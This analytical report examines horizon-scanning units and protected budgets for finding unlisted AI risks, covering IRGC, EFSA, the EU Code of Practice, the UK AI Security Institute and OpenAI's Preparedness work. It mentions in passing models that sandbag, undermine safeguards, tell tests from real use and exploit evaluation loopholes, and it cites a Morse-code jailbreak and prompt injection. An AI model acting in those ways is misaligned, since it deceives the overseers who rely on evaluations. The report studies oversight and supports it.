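# Horizon-scanning units and protected budgets for discovering new AI risks

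## What is a horizon-scanning unit for AI risk, and what would a protected budget protect?

A horizon-scanning unit for AI risk is a small standing team that looks for dangers its parent organisation does not yet test for. A protected (or ring-fenced) budget is money, staff time or computing power reserved for the team, which nobody else in the organisation may move to another use. Governments and regulators already run comparable teams for food, medicines and public policy, but the practice is young in AI. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, lists horizon scanning among the techniques that AI risk assessors do not yet use widely.

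Suppose a company has two safety teams, a cyber team and a scanning team. The cyber team receives a new model some weeks before release and tests whether it can break into a series of practice networks. A threshold written in advance requires the company to add safeguards or hold the model back if it would give substantial help to a person mounting a cyberattack. The team compares its results with the threshold and reports by a fixed date. The scanning team receives the same model and looks for things that could go wrong with it, or with the way people use it, that nobody at the company is measuring. It might spend a month reading complaints from people who talk to the model for hours every night, and find a pattern worth testing or nothing at all. Because it has no threshold to test against, it can't say when it has finished, as the cyber team can.

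Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face this choice. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that names the dangers the company tests for and the steps it will take if a model crosses a threshold. Each of these dangers is a tracked category. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or speeding up AI research, and on tendencies such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They found less systematic attention to how people access a model and what they connect it to.

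Safety institutes, some of which are called "security" institutes, are the government counterpart. They evaluate advanced AI and study its risks. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have one. They too must divide their effort between the listed risks and those missing from the list.

A list of risks is useful because nobody can test for everything, but people who use it also learn to look for what is on it. *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015), from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), gives an example from engineering. Risk assessors at nuclear power plants routinely consider a plane crash, while assessors of other infrastructure generally do not, although a plane can hit either. Each group has gradually settled which possibilities to consider. Catalogues of AI risks may have a similar effect, and Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that they can give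 a misleading sense of completeness.

### Horizon scanning, emerging risk, signal

The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) defines horizon scanning as a methodical search through information for possible dangers, new issues and openings that lie further ahead than the parliamentary term, a definition taken from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day. The European Food Safety Authority's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* page uses visibility instead of a date, describing the aim as finding early hints that do not yet appear in current research or the media. The European definition suits AI better, because a British parliamentary term can run to five years, and a unit that looked only beyond it would miss most of the AI risks it exists to find.

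IRGC defines an emerging risk as a new risk, or a familiar one that becomes apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions. Its web page *Emerging risk* adds that people perceive the risk as potentially significant but may not understand it well enough to choose a remedy with confidence. The familiar kind is easy to forget. Song and colleagues mention an AI system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a flaw that came to light only after release. Bomb-making was already a known danger, but this way of getting the instructions was new. A unit that looked only for new kinds of harm would have considered the flaw outside its remit.

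Drug regulators define "signal" most exactly. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines it as information suggesting a new causal link between a medicine and an effect, or a new aspect of a known link, that someone judges likely enough to justify checking. The definition also works for AI if "model" replaces "medicine". People who do futures work use the word more loosely. Their "weak signals" begin as background noise and may or may not turn into a pattern. The stricter usage helps a team with few staff, because a report counts as a signal only after somebody has judged it worth a day's work.

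### Three activities that share the name red teaming

In cybersecurity and the armed forces, a red team plays the attacker. It breaks into its own employer's network or building, with permission, and reports how it got in. The term dates from American exercises of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In intelligence work, a red team can also be a group that argues against the accepted reading of the evidence, and a small standing team that does this is called a red cell. AI researchers also use "red teaming" to mean probing a model with hostile or unusual inputs to see what it does. Red teaming without a preset list of harms is called open-ended red teaming.

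A scanning unit might borrow from all of these methods. But simulated attackers know beforehand what counts as success, so they tend to find new routes to a known loss. Someone who argues against the accepted view needs one to attack, and there usually isn't one about a danger nobody has noticed. Open-ended probing comes nearest to the unit's purpose. Song and colleagues would extend red teaming from finished systems to the specification, the description of how a system ought to behave, to find loopholes that appear only under unusual conditions. But the prober still mostly sees a model in a laboratory, where prompting can't reveal a harm that depends on a million people forming the same habit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many harms emerge only after companies have built the model into products and put them into use at scale.

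### What the unit does, in order

European drug regulators follow a series of steps from detecting a signal to recommending action. For an AI unit, these steps reduce to five tasks: collect signals, sort them, check them, argue the case, and hand over to someone who can act.

Collecting means gathering hints from any source, including user complaints, research papers, incident databases and odd results in another team's evaluation. Employees of the reinsurer Swiss Re, one of IRGC's examples, use an internal system called SONAR to report anything they think may point to a new risk. Every source is biased in some way. Many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so Ziosi and colleagues expect them to favour the events that drew the most public attention over the most probable or most severe ones. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends keeping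 the collecting open-ended, and warns that the biases of the people doing it may also lead them to leave out important information.

Sorting discards most of what a unit collects. For 2024, EFSA collected 65 emerging issues, examined 38 of them further and judged seven to be emerging risks. In its report for 2025, EFSA (2026) names four. EFSA calls anything that may merit further evaluation an "emerging issue" and uses "emerging risk" only for items that it judges to be risks after sorting. IRGC expects a good deal of waste at this stage and asks managers to tolerate it. It also acknowledges that filtering requires some assumption about likelihood, even though nobody has reliable early figures for how likely or how bad a new risk is. The people sorting therefore have to guess, and their guesses determine which risks the rest of the organisation hears about.

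To check a suspected side effect of a medicine, assessors at the European Medicines Agency ask whether it was already known, how many cases support it and how consistent they are, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and how serious and reversible the effect is. An AI unit can ask the same questions about a suspected failure, and can often test it more directly by trying to reproduce it on the model a few thousand times. That requires access to the model and computers to run it on, without which the unit can only pass on unconfirmed reports.

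The unit then has to argue its case, usually before there is clear proof. Song and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which an early remedy may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make a remedy impossible. IRGC found that organisations take up a new risk gradually, as decision-makers become familiar with it over repeated conversations. It advises the person in charge not to become a "prophet of doom", and to announce when a risk comes off the list as well as when one goes on.

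The last task is to hand a risk over from what IRGC calls the "conductor", who runs the search, to the "risk owner", who is responsible for acting on it. In an AI company, a successful handover might mean a new tracked category with its own test, threshold and staff. The scanning unit's best finding then moves to another team's budget, which makes it harder for the unit to show managers what it has produced recently.

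### What can be protected, and from whom

IRGC says the conductor and team "must have the mission and resources to lead the process" but doesn't specify the resources. An AI unit could lose five things, and different people have reason to take each of them.

| Resource | What happens without protection | Who has reason to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Staff help with release testing for a month and never come back | Managers with a launch date |
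| Money | Grants and contracts go to problems already on the list | Finance heads; ministries and funders at budget time |
| Computing power | Experiments queue behind training runs and customers | Research and product teams |
| Model access | The unit sees a model late, or only in its public version | Security and release staff; for a safety institute, the developer |
| Choice of topics | The unit answers its sponsor's questions | The sponsor |

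A unit can keep all its staff and funding and still spend the year on questions sent down by its director's superiors. Under IRGC's procedure, senior decision-makers choose which issues go forward and what resources they receive. This is sensible, but it also leaves the choice of topics to the people under the most pressure. The host organization also does not always want to learn about new risks. IRGC observes that in many fields interested parties avoid accountability by not seeking credible information on a new risk, and cites American food manufacturers who opposed public funding for research into the harms of trans fats. The choice of topics is therefore the hardest of the five things to protect, and a budget line does little to protect it.

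A funder can still review a ring-fenced unit every three years and close it. The ring fence prevents anyone from quietly moving the unit's resources elsewhere mid-year, when a launch is slipping and the scanning team looks as if it has time to spare.

### The argument for protection, and the view against it

One can put the case as a short argument:

1. Work on known threats has deadlines, owners and metrics.
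2. The search for unlisted threats has none of these.
3. When staff, money or computing power run short, managers take them from the work whose loss will go unnoticed longest.
4. So managers under pressure cut the search first, even if they sincerely value it.
5. An organisation that wants the search to continue should therefore put its resources out of those managers' reach.

(Organisation theorists know the two kinds of work as exploitation and exploration.)

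IRGC offers support for the second premise, noting that avoided risks are often invisible, that benefits may take years to show, and that attempts to put a monetary value on the work are of limited use. But the arrangement the premise describes can change. EU food law requires EFSA to look for emerging risks, and the authority publishes counts of them every year. The counts are poor metrics, because a fall from seven emerging risks to four might mean safer food, a weaker search or chance. Still, a legal duty is a way to keep the search going without first setting up a protected budget.

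The third premise is a claim about how managers behave, and it needs evidence. IRGC reports a common wait-and-see attitude and a tendency to put current risks ahead of future ones. IRGC drew on interviews and workshops with practitioners, so this is an informed impression rather than a count of budgets cut. The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that the search is worth more than whatever the same people and computers would otherwise have done. If they would have caught a real flaw in the cyber safeguards, protecting the search meant missing it.

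The main rival view is that everyone should look for unknown risks. The Government Office for Science says that "Everyone in the Civil Service has a responsibility to think about the future", and IRGC insists that work on emerging risks must not be a stand-alone exercise. Staff who work with the models and users every day are the most likely to notice something odd, and line managers are the people able to act on it. A separate unit may have neither the knowledge nor the authority. It may also become a token, so that other staff stop looking for risks because that is now the unit's job, and leaders point to the unit when journalists ask questions.

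Yet neither body relies solely on scanning by everyone. The Government Office for Science keeps a central team that gives civil servants resources, support and advice, and IRGC wants its conductor. Hardly anyone proposes having no specialists. The two sides disagree about whether specialists should mainly help others to look, which takes a few posts and good contacts, or do the looking themselves, with their own experiments, models and choice of questions.

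The two views also predict different failures. If the argument for protection is right, unprotected units should shrink or drift into release testing when their host organisations come under strain. If the rival view is right, protected units should survive but produce findings that nobody uses. Both failures could occur in the same organisation. Intelligence agencies, government foresight offices and drug regulators have run similar teams for long enough that we can check these predictions against their experience.

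## Who has proposed standing units for AI, and what do institutes and funders already have?

People who think AI organisations search too little for unlisted risks have proposed better methods, a set process for each new model, a named team, or a fixed share of funding. Most propose methods or processes, which are the easiest to drop. A developer can skip an exploratory exercise in a busy quarter without telling anyone, whereas someone has to decide to close a team. Only one of the main proposals is for a standing team, and none is for a team with protected staff, money and computing power.

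### Methods for risks without a precedent

The Singapore Consensus calls for horizon-scanning methods but does not discuss who should do this work or how to pay for it. It covers technical research and leaves out policy, so the omission is not evidence against standing units. Song and colleagues put horizon scanning under "explorative foresight", together with scenario planning and threat modelling (working out who might cause a harm and by what steps). They list it beside techniques that other industries already use, including the Delphi method and bow-tie diagrams. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see the others' answers and revise their own. A bow-tie diagram shows a feared event between its possible causes and its consequences.

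They also suggest field tests of AI systems, which could start small and controlled and then spread gradually into ordinary use, as drug trials do, so that researchers uncover new risks and side effects as the tests expand. These tests may do more for discovery than scenario planning, because they can reveal risks that planners could not imagine.

It is less clear whether anyone has a method good enough to give to a standing team. Ziosi and colleagues review the techniques engineers use to find hazards and doubt that they would work for AI. In one of these, the hazard and operability study, a group works through a design with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what would cause each departure from the intended state and what would follow. In a chemical plant, a departure might be no flow in a pipe or more pressure in a tank. The technique suits a plant because engineers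 can list its pipes and what each is for. Nobody can draw up such a list for a model that people use for everything from tax returns to companionship. Past incidents are only a partial guide, since future accidents may look nothing like them.

Ziosi and colleagues leave open the problem of how to identify events with no historical precedent, which they classify as a mismatch with established risk management. By contrast, they attribute the neglect of how people access and deploy models to poor implementation, which more effort could fix.

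The classification supports a good argument against standing units. If no reliable method exists, a team of five could spend its protected budget for three years and be unable to show that it had searched well. Supporters can reply that somebody has to develop the method, and that people who return to cyber testing every six weeks are unlikely to do it. That reply seems right to me only if the host judges the unit as a research group for its first few years and does not yet rely on it for warnings.

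Ziosi and colleagues also name who should work on the problem: developers' safety teams, the people who maintain incident databases, security experts, foresight researchers, regulators and intergovernmental bodies. Because the list includes so many groups, each can reasonably expect another to start.

### A process with testers inside and outside the company

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, set out a process for developers in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer starts with the risks in published catalogues and may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Internal and external red teamers then probe the model without preset categories. The developer sorts their findings in several increasingly thorough rounds, and does a further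 risk analysis if it finds a new and severe risk.

Campos and colleagues give an example of a discovery that involves how much text a model can read at once. A developer might assume that a model can help with a biological weapon only if it learned the relevant biology in training. Once the model can read very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge, and the developer has to redo the risk assessment. Like the bomb instructions in Morse code, this is a new route to a danger already listed. They design their red teaming mainly to find such routes, which earlier risk modelling missed.

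They ask that the testers have "adequate resources, time, and access to the model", and that developers promise not to interfere with or suppress what outsiders find. They give no figure for the resources and no rule to stop a manager from taking them back.

Their timetable makes this omission more serious. To avoid delaying a release, they recommend doing most of the risk work before training ends, including setting thresholds and predicting which safeguards the model will need. Measuring the model against the thresholds and open-ended red teaming have to wait for the model itself. This is a sensible way to save time, but it puts open-ended red teaming in the same weeks as the release tests, when the people and computers needed for both are likely to be scarcest. A standing team would also have work in the quieter months, such as reading complaints about models already on sale.

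Campos and colleagues do propose an audit function that is isolated from peer pressure and can challenge management's decisions. But auditors mainly check whether the company followed its rules, and no rule covers an unlisted danger. Campos and colleagues do not propose the same independence for the people searching for new risks.

Even so, their process would be an advance for some companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 10 per cent for internal open-ended red teaming, because the company describes a strong network of testers without clearly committing them to look for new kinds of risk. (The full title is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).)

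### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has put a comparable process into its Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and which companies can sign. The code is a voluntary way to meet the extra duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety part, which is available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

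Signatories agree to examine four "systemic" risks in every case: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for others by listing risks that could stem from their models, using incidents, near misses, monitoring after release, and warnings from regulators and safety institutes. They then study the nature and sources of each risk and decide which count as systemic. The drafters explain that a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Even a new harm falls outside the definition if an older, weaker model could cause it equally well.

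Open-ended testing comes later, when the company analyses the risks it has already identified. For each risk, it must do some testing without a fixed script to look for unexpected behaviours. A tester studying cyberattacks may well find something unrelated, which the company can add to the list next time. But the measures on identifying and analysing risks do not require any testing that isn't tied to an identified risk.

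An earlier draft of the Code may have gave exploration a more prominent place.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has written two sample policies showing how a developer might comply with the Code. The first, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, is based on the Code's third draft. It has a separate chapter on exploratory research and open-ended red teaming, with sections on using the findings and sharing the tools, and its summary gives the aim as discovering "unforeseen risks". The second, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is a rewrite to fit the final Code. It has no such chapter and includes open-ended testing as one feature of model evaluation, with the aim of finding "unexpected behaviors and properties". METR presents neither version as its ideal, so the change more likely reflects the Code's wording than a shift in METR's views.

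The later sample adds a step in which the developer reviews a wide range of harms, in areas such as concentration of power, economic security and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The developer then explains in the model's public documentation why it included or excluded each risk, so outsiders can dispute its reasons for leaving a risk out.

The Code is also useful on measurement, where proposals for scanning units tend to be vague. A company normally has to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, but for risks beyond the four compulsory ones it may use other criteria where tiers do not fit. It therefore can't set a new risk aside merely because nobody knows how to measure it yet.

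After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning where it writes it out. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A university scanning team could work well on these terms if someone else paid its staff. But the company writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may withhold access if it can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

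### The request for a foresight unit

The same group of experts made the clearest request for a standing team. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs describe what they saw at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. They write that the staff were exceptional but few, and constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the Office's work. They asked the Office to set up a foresight unit of people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI.

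This is some of the best evidence for the claim that deadlines crowd out the search for new risks, because the chairs had worked with the Office for nine months and were describing it specifically. But it is still their impression of one young institution during an unusually hectic period, and they don't say how many projects were postponed or staff reassigned.

The unit they want would also differ from the scanning team described earlier. It would follow technical trends and advise the Office on enforcement and on its work with the AI industry. It might notice early that models had begun to work for days without supervision, but it would be less likely to notice that lonely teenagers were using models as therapists. That information comes from users and doctors, and the statement doesn't mention collecting it.

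The chairs also do not ask for the unit to be protected. It would sit in the same Office, under the same deadlines, and its technically gifted staff would be the obvious people to borrow when an enforcement case ran late. The chairs do endorse a call for 100 staff in the AI Safety unit and 200 across the whole team that implements the Act. More staff would ease the pressure, but if the Commission funded only half of the request, enforcement would have the stronger claim. The European Commission says the Office has more than 125 employees, six units and two advisers. None of the units has foresight in its title, though the AI Safety unit may do some of this work.

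### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety.

A company with a $3 billion research budget could comply with the call from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues by moving $1 billion to safety and spending all of it on safeguards against cyberattacks. Their list of research problems does include emerging challenges, meaning failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory. But they set no share of the money for these challenges, and the category covers only failures that someone has already identified.

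A much larger safety budget could plausibly leave room for exploration in the first year, since a department of a thousand people can spare five more easily than a department of twenty. After that, the known problems can absorb almost any sum, because a cyber team can always use another practice network and another month of computing time. The one-third rule changes how much money goes to safety, but the managers who already divide the safety budget would still decide how to divide it. Reserving even 2 per cent of that budget for unlisted risks would cost far less and do more for the search for new risks.

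Major publications of 2026 have not added a proposal for a protected unit. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately offer no solutions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, review the evidence for governments but make no policy recommendations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a programme with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends joint action in five areas: safety evaluation, verification, incident response, the governance of agents and open models, and training and tools for countries that lack them. A standing search for unlisted risks is not one of the five. The programme's experts accept that some catastrophic risks need "forward-looking assessment", since nobody yet understands what would trigger them, but in their summary they do not assign that work to any particular body.

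### What governments have built

In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government left AI to existing regulators and promised to support them with central functions, including cross-sector risk assessment and horizon scanning. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later formed a central risk team. The function was evidently still active in March 2025, when *Looking ahead*, an Oxford analysis of how the EU's AI Office and Britain's institute might cooperate, suggested that it monitor risks jointly with a unit of the AI Office. Such a team can compare risks across the whole economy, but it depends on information from regulators and departments and has no obvious way to reproduce a suspected failure on an unreleased model.

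The UK's AI Security Institute has the equipment to look for new AI risks. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023, and it tests models from the leading developers, often before release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government presented this as the next step in the same work. Critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of technology on society, objected that ministers were removing a whole class of harms from the institute's remit.

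The episode shows that a scanning unit could lose control of its topics while keeping its resources. The institute kept its money and its access to models, but a single announcement by a minister changed the range of questions it would study. If an evaluator had found a new form of discrimination in a model the following week, it would have been less clear whose job it was to pursue it.

The institute has nonetheless kept a line of work on societal resilience, which studies how people use AI after release, including in ways that developers did not anticipate. For example, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a survey in which about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so every day. Researchers also studied an online forum for users of AI companions during outages. Posts surged, and some users described anxiety,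 poor sleep and other symptoms that resembled withdrawal. This work is close to what a scanning unit would do, but the institute has not publicly committed to keeping staff on such questions when a major model arrives for testing.

The European Union takes a different approach. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the conditions for extra duties under the Act. Alerts protect the last step of the work, the handover, because outsiders can report a risk to the regulator without waiting for its managers to ask. However, the wording sets a high bar for early signals. An expert with a few odd reports and a hunch cannot yet identify a concrete risk, and would first need someone with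 time and model access to check the reports.

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre works with companies on voluntary standards, evaluates American and foreign models, and concentrates on what the department calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This focus excludes most of what a scanning unit would handle, because a demonstrable risk has already been collected, sorted and checked. Staff may still notice unexpected behaviour during an evaluation, but their mandate gives them little reason to spend a month investigating it.

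The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to a shared international watch for new AI risks. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", by which they mean risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. This was reasonable, since other bodies were assessing those subjects. But new risks can also arise when an old model is used in a new setting, and the narrower scope makes those risks easier to miss. The report also synthesises existing research, so it can include a danger only after researchers have studied it.

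According to the same paper, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A government that relies only on release tests is more exposed to this than one that also studies what happens after release. Many governments do neither, and the World Internet Conference programme's assessment of 24 countries found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

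### What funders ask researchers to study

Independent researchers could do some of the searching for new risks if funders paid for it. The largest recent test of this was a February 2025 call for technical safety research from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred those it most wanted to fund, and described kinds of project it would rather not receive. It also admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew well.

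The funder deserves credit for the admission, and the practice is easy to defend because evaluators judge proposals better in fields they understand and a star saves applicants months of guessing. But it also means that the funder's existing knowledge shapes what applicants propose. With 21 topics listed and some of them starred, a researcher with an uncertain idea about an unlisted danger has a strong incentive to rewrite it until it fits one. The funder will then receive few unusual proposals and may conclude that few people have unusual ideas.

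Britain's AI institute launched the Systemic Safety Grants with two public research funders in 2024. The organisers said the future risks were largely unknown, and invited proposals on how to make society, and systems such as health care and finance, more resilient to AI. Applicants could propose work on a risk the institute had not thought of. Reviewers still had to choose among the proposals, so their knowledge came in at the end of the process instead of at the beginning.

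The published figures are not strictly comparable because some are annual budgets and others are single grant rounds. None includes a stated share for unlisted risks.

| Body or scheme | Published size | Main direction of the work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Serious risks with security implications, with some work on societal resilience |
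| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | Enforcing and supporting the AI Act |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its old name | Standards and "demonstrable risks" |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | 21 listed areas of technical research |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5 million in all; up to £200,000 a project in the first round | Risks to society, with topics proposed by applicants |

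The scheme that allows the widest choice of topics is among the smallest, and it is temporary. A grant-holder who spots something worrying in the last month of a project has a paper to write and a new job to find, whereas a standing unit would still employ them the following month, when they would need to start checking it.

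## What did AI developers promise, and what became of it?

In 2023 OpenAI made two promises that together would have come close to a protected scanning unit, but neither lasted two years. In July it promised a safety team a fixed share of its computing power, and in December it promised to search continually for catastrophic risks that nobody had listed yet. However, the safety team had a different job, and OpenAI did not say what staff, money or computing power the search would have.

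### The search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI announced a Preparedness team in October 2023, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. The team started with four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that could act and copy themselves without human help. Madry's written statement to the US Senate, *Aleksander Madry Statement*, also described a "dedicated workstream" for risks that "we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

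The details came on 18 December 2023 in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Seeking out unknown unknowns was the second of its five main elements, and OpenAI conceded that its list of tracked categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". A new danger would have passed through the company like this:

1. The Preparedness team follows research and watches for misuse of OpenAI's models, looking for signs of a risk outside the list.
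2. If it finds one, it drafts a change to the framework and sets out the evidence for and against.
3. The case goes into a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and a Safety Advisory Group of staff from different departments.
4. The group weighs the case, and its chair passes it to the leadership with suggested next steps.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. The board can reverse the decision.

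For a severe risk that was developing quickly, the team could ask the group to deal with its report urgently.

This handover was well designed. A junior researcher with a worrying finding would have known where to send it, and the board would have seen the case even if the chief executive disliked it. OpenAI described the earlier steps in much less detail. It named only two specific sources of signals, and one of them, misuse, leaves out harm to people who use a model as its makers intended. It also did not say how many staff, how much money or how much computing power the workstream would get. The search had to compete with the same team's other work, which included designing and running the tests for the four listed categories, keeping the scores up to date and forecasting future risks.

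In its sample scorecard, OpenAI rated each of the four named risks before and after safeguards, and added a fifth row for unknown unknowns, rated "Low" both times. The company labelled all the scores as illustrative. Still, the fifth row could have blocked a release, because the framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored above "medium" in a tracked category after safeguards. OpenAI defined each level and sketched tests for the four named risks, but it did not define a "medium" unknown risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

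In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry also said that people sitting in a room would never think of some unknown unknowns, however clever they were, and that the company would learn of them only by watching how the public used its models. He used this to explain OpenAI's policy of releasing models carefully and in stages. He is surely right about discovery, and Ziosi and colleagues also hold that many harms emerge only in use. But customers are then the first to encounter new harms, and the policy helps the company discover them only if someone there has time to review the evidence from public use.

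### The Preparedness Challenge

The workstream's one known product is a competition, the Preparedness Challenge. OpenAI launched it alongside the team in October 2023 to find "less obvious areas of concern" and recruit staff, and later described it as part of the workstream. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, up to ten winners would each receive $25,000 in credits for using the company's models. Hundreds of entries arrived in half a dozen languages. Staff graded them on clarity, technical rigour, uniqueness and the scale of the possible damage. The best entries came with a proof of concept and explained what AI added to a plan that somebody could carry out without it.

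OpenAI announced ten winners and published nine of the ideas:

- setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country
- identifying private information that people discuss or release in public settings
- making it easier to reverse-engineer classified or sensitive information
- impeding people's access to medical care
- picking out targets for blackmail and scams
- causing plane crashes by accessing radio frequencies and disrupting flight paths
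- using prompt injection (planting instructions in the text a model reads) to draw out dangerous responses
- running ransomware attacks at scale
- interfering with the doses of medicine that patients receive

Some of these were less new than the workstream's title suggests. Ransomware is a form of cyberattack, which OpenAI already tracked. The ideas about aircraft and medicine may also be cyberattacks on targets the company had not considered. They are still useful, because a scanning unit should also find new routes to known dangers. The financial crisis is the most interesting of the nine, because it fits none of the four categories neatly and could do damage on the scale OpenAI calls catastrophic.

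About 70 per cent of the contest's entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, for instance in radicalising others online or influencing politics. The company's announcement had invited people to suggest less obvious risks, but it also included a list of risks with persuasion first. The list may have steered entrants, or many of them may have thought persuasion the greatest danger anyway. The results don't show which explanation is right, though a contest without a published list might have.

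OpenAI also set the topic as "catastrophic misuse", so entrants had to imagine someone deliberately using AI to cause great harm. A person worried about lonely people growing dependent on a chatbot had no obvious reason to enter.

The Challenge was a cheap experiment, costing at most $250,000 in credits, and OpenAI said it revealed new types of risk. But it ran for only one round, and a competition covers only the first two of a scanning unit's tasks, collecting and sorting ideas. Someone then has to spend weeks checking, for example, whether a model could help start a bank run. OpenAI said the ideas would improve its testing, but none of the nine became its own category when the company next revised its list.

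### Five criteria in place of a workstream

That revision came on 15 April 2025. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI uses a "holistic risk assessment" to decide which dangers to track. The assessment draws on internal research and signals and, where appropriate, on advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. OpenAI promises to review the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, but it no longer promises a dedicated workstream to look for risks outside them, as it did in 2023.

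A danger now becomes a tracked category only if it meets five criteria. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table applies the criteria to the financial crisis scenario from OpenAI's own competition and to emotional dependence, which Britain's AI Security Institute has begun to study. The last two columns are rough judgements.

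| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Deliberately caused financial crisis | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Probably met: false rumours could start a run on a bank | Unclear: nobody has traced a path to harm on this scale |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Doubtful: nobody can stage a bank run as a test | Doubtful before release: the harm builds over months |
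| Severe | A believable scenario that ends in severe harm | Met | Possible across many millions of users, but hard to show |
| Net new | Impossible in that form, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Arguable: crises are old, but a cheap one might be new | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm felt at once, or with no feasible remedy | Probably met | Not met: it is gradual, and the company can change the product |

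Measurement is the hardest criterion for a newly noticed risk to meet. A team can usually build a test that closely tracks a harm only after working out how the harm comes about, so someone who brings the company a strange pattern in user complaints will not have one. Under the 2023 procedure, OpenAI would have added the category first and worked out "how to create gradations" as part of the same assessment.

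OpenAI foresaw the difficulty and created a second tier, Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the five criteria. It has committed to working out how each might cause harm, developing ways to measure it and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results of periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes. A new risk could therefore enter the framework without passing the test in the table.

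OpenAI lists five capabilities in this tier, including sandbagging and undermining safeguards. Neither had its own category in 2023, when the company tested for deception under persuasion. The list grew after the workstream disappeared, and the additions are sensible. A defender of the new text could fairly say that OpenAI's researchers notice new dangers in their ordinary work and don't need a special process for it.

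Someone still has to notice and describe a danger before it can enter the second tier. The tier also covers only capabilities, meaning what a model can do, whereas emotional dependence arises from how people use a model, and a fairly weak model can cause it. OpenAI studies how its products affect emotional well-being, but it does so outside the framework, where no threshold can hold back a release.

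Most entrants to the Preparedness Challenge had stressed the danger of persuasion, but about a year and a half after the contest opened, OpenAI removed it from the severe risks covered by its framework. The company argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risk did not fit the criteria. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations.

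### Did anything of value disappear?

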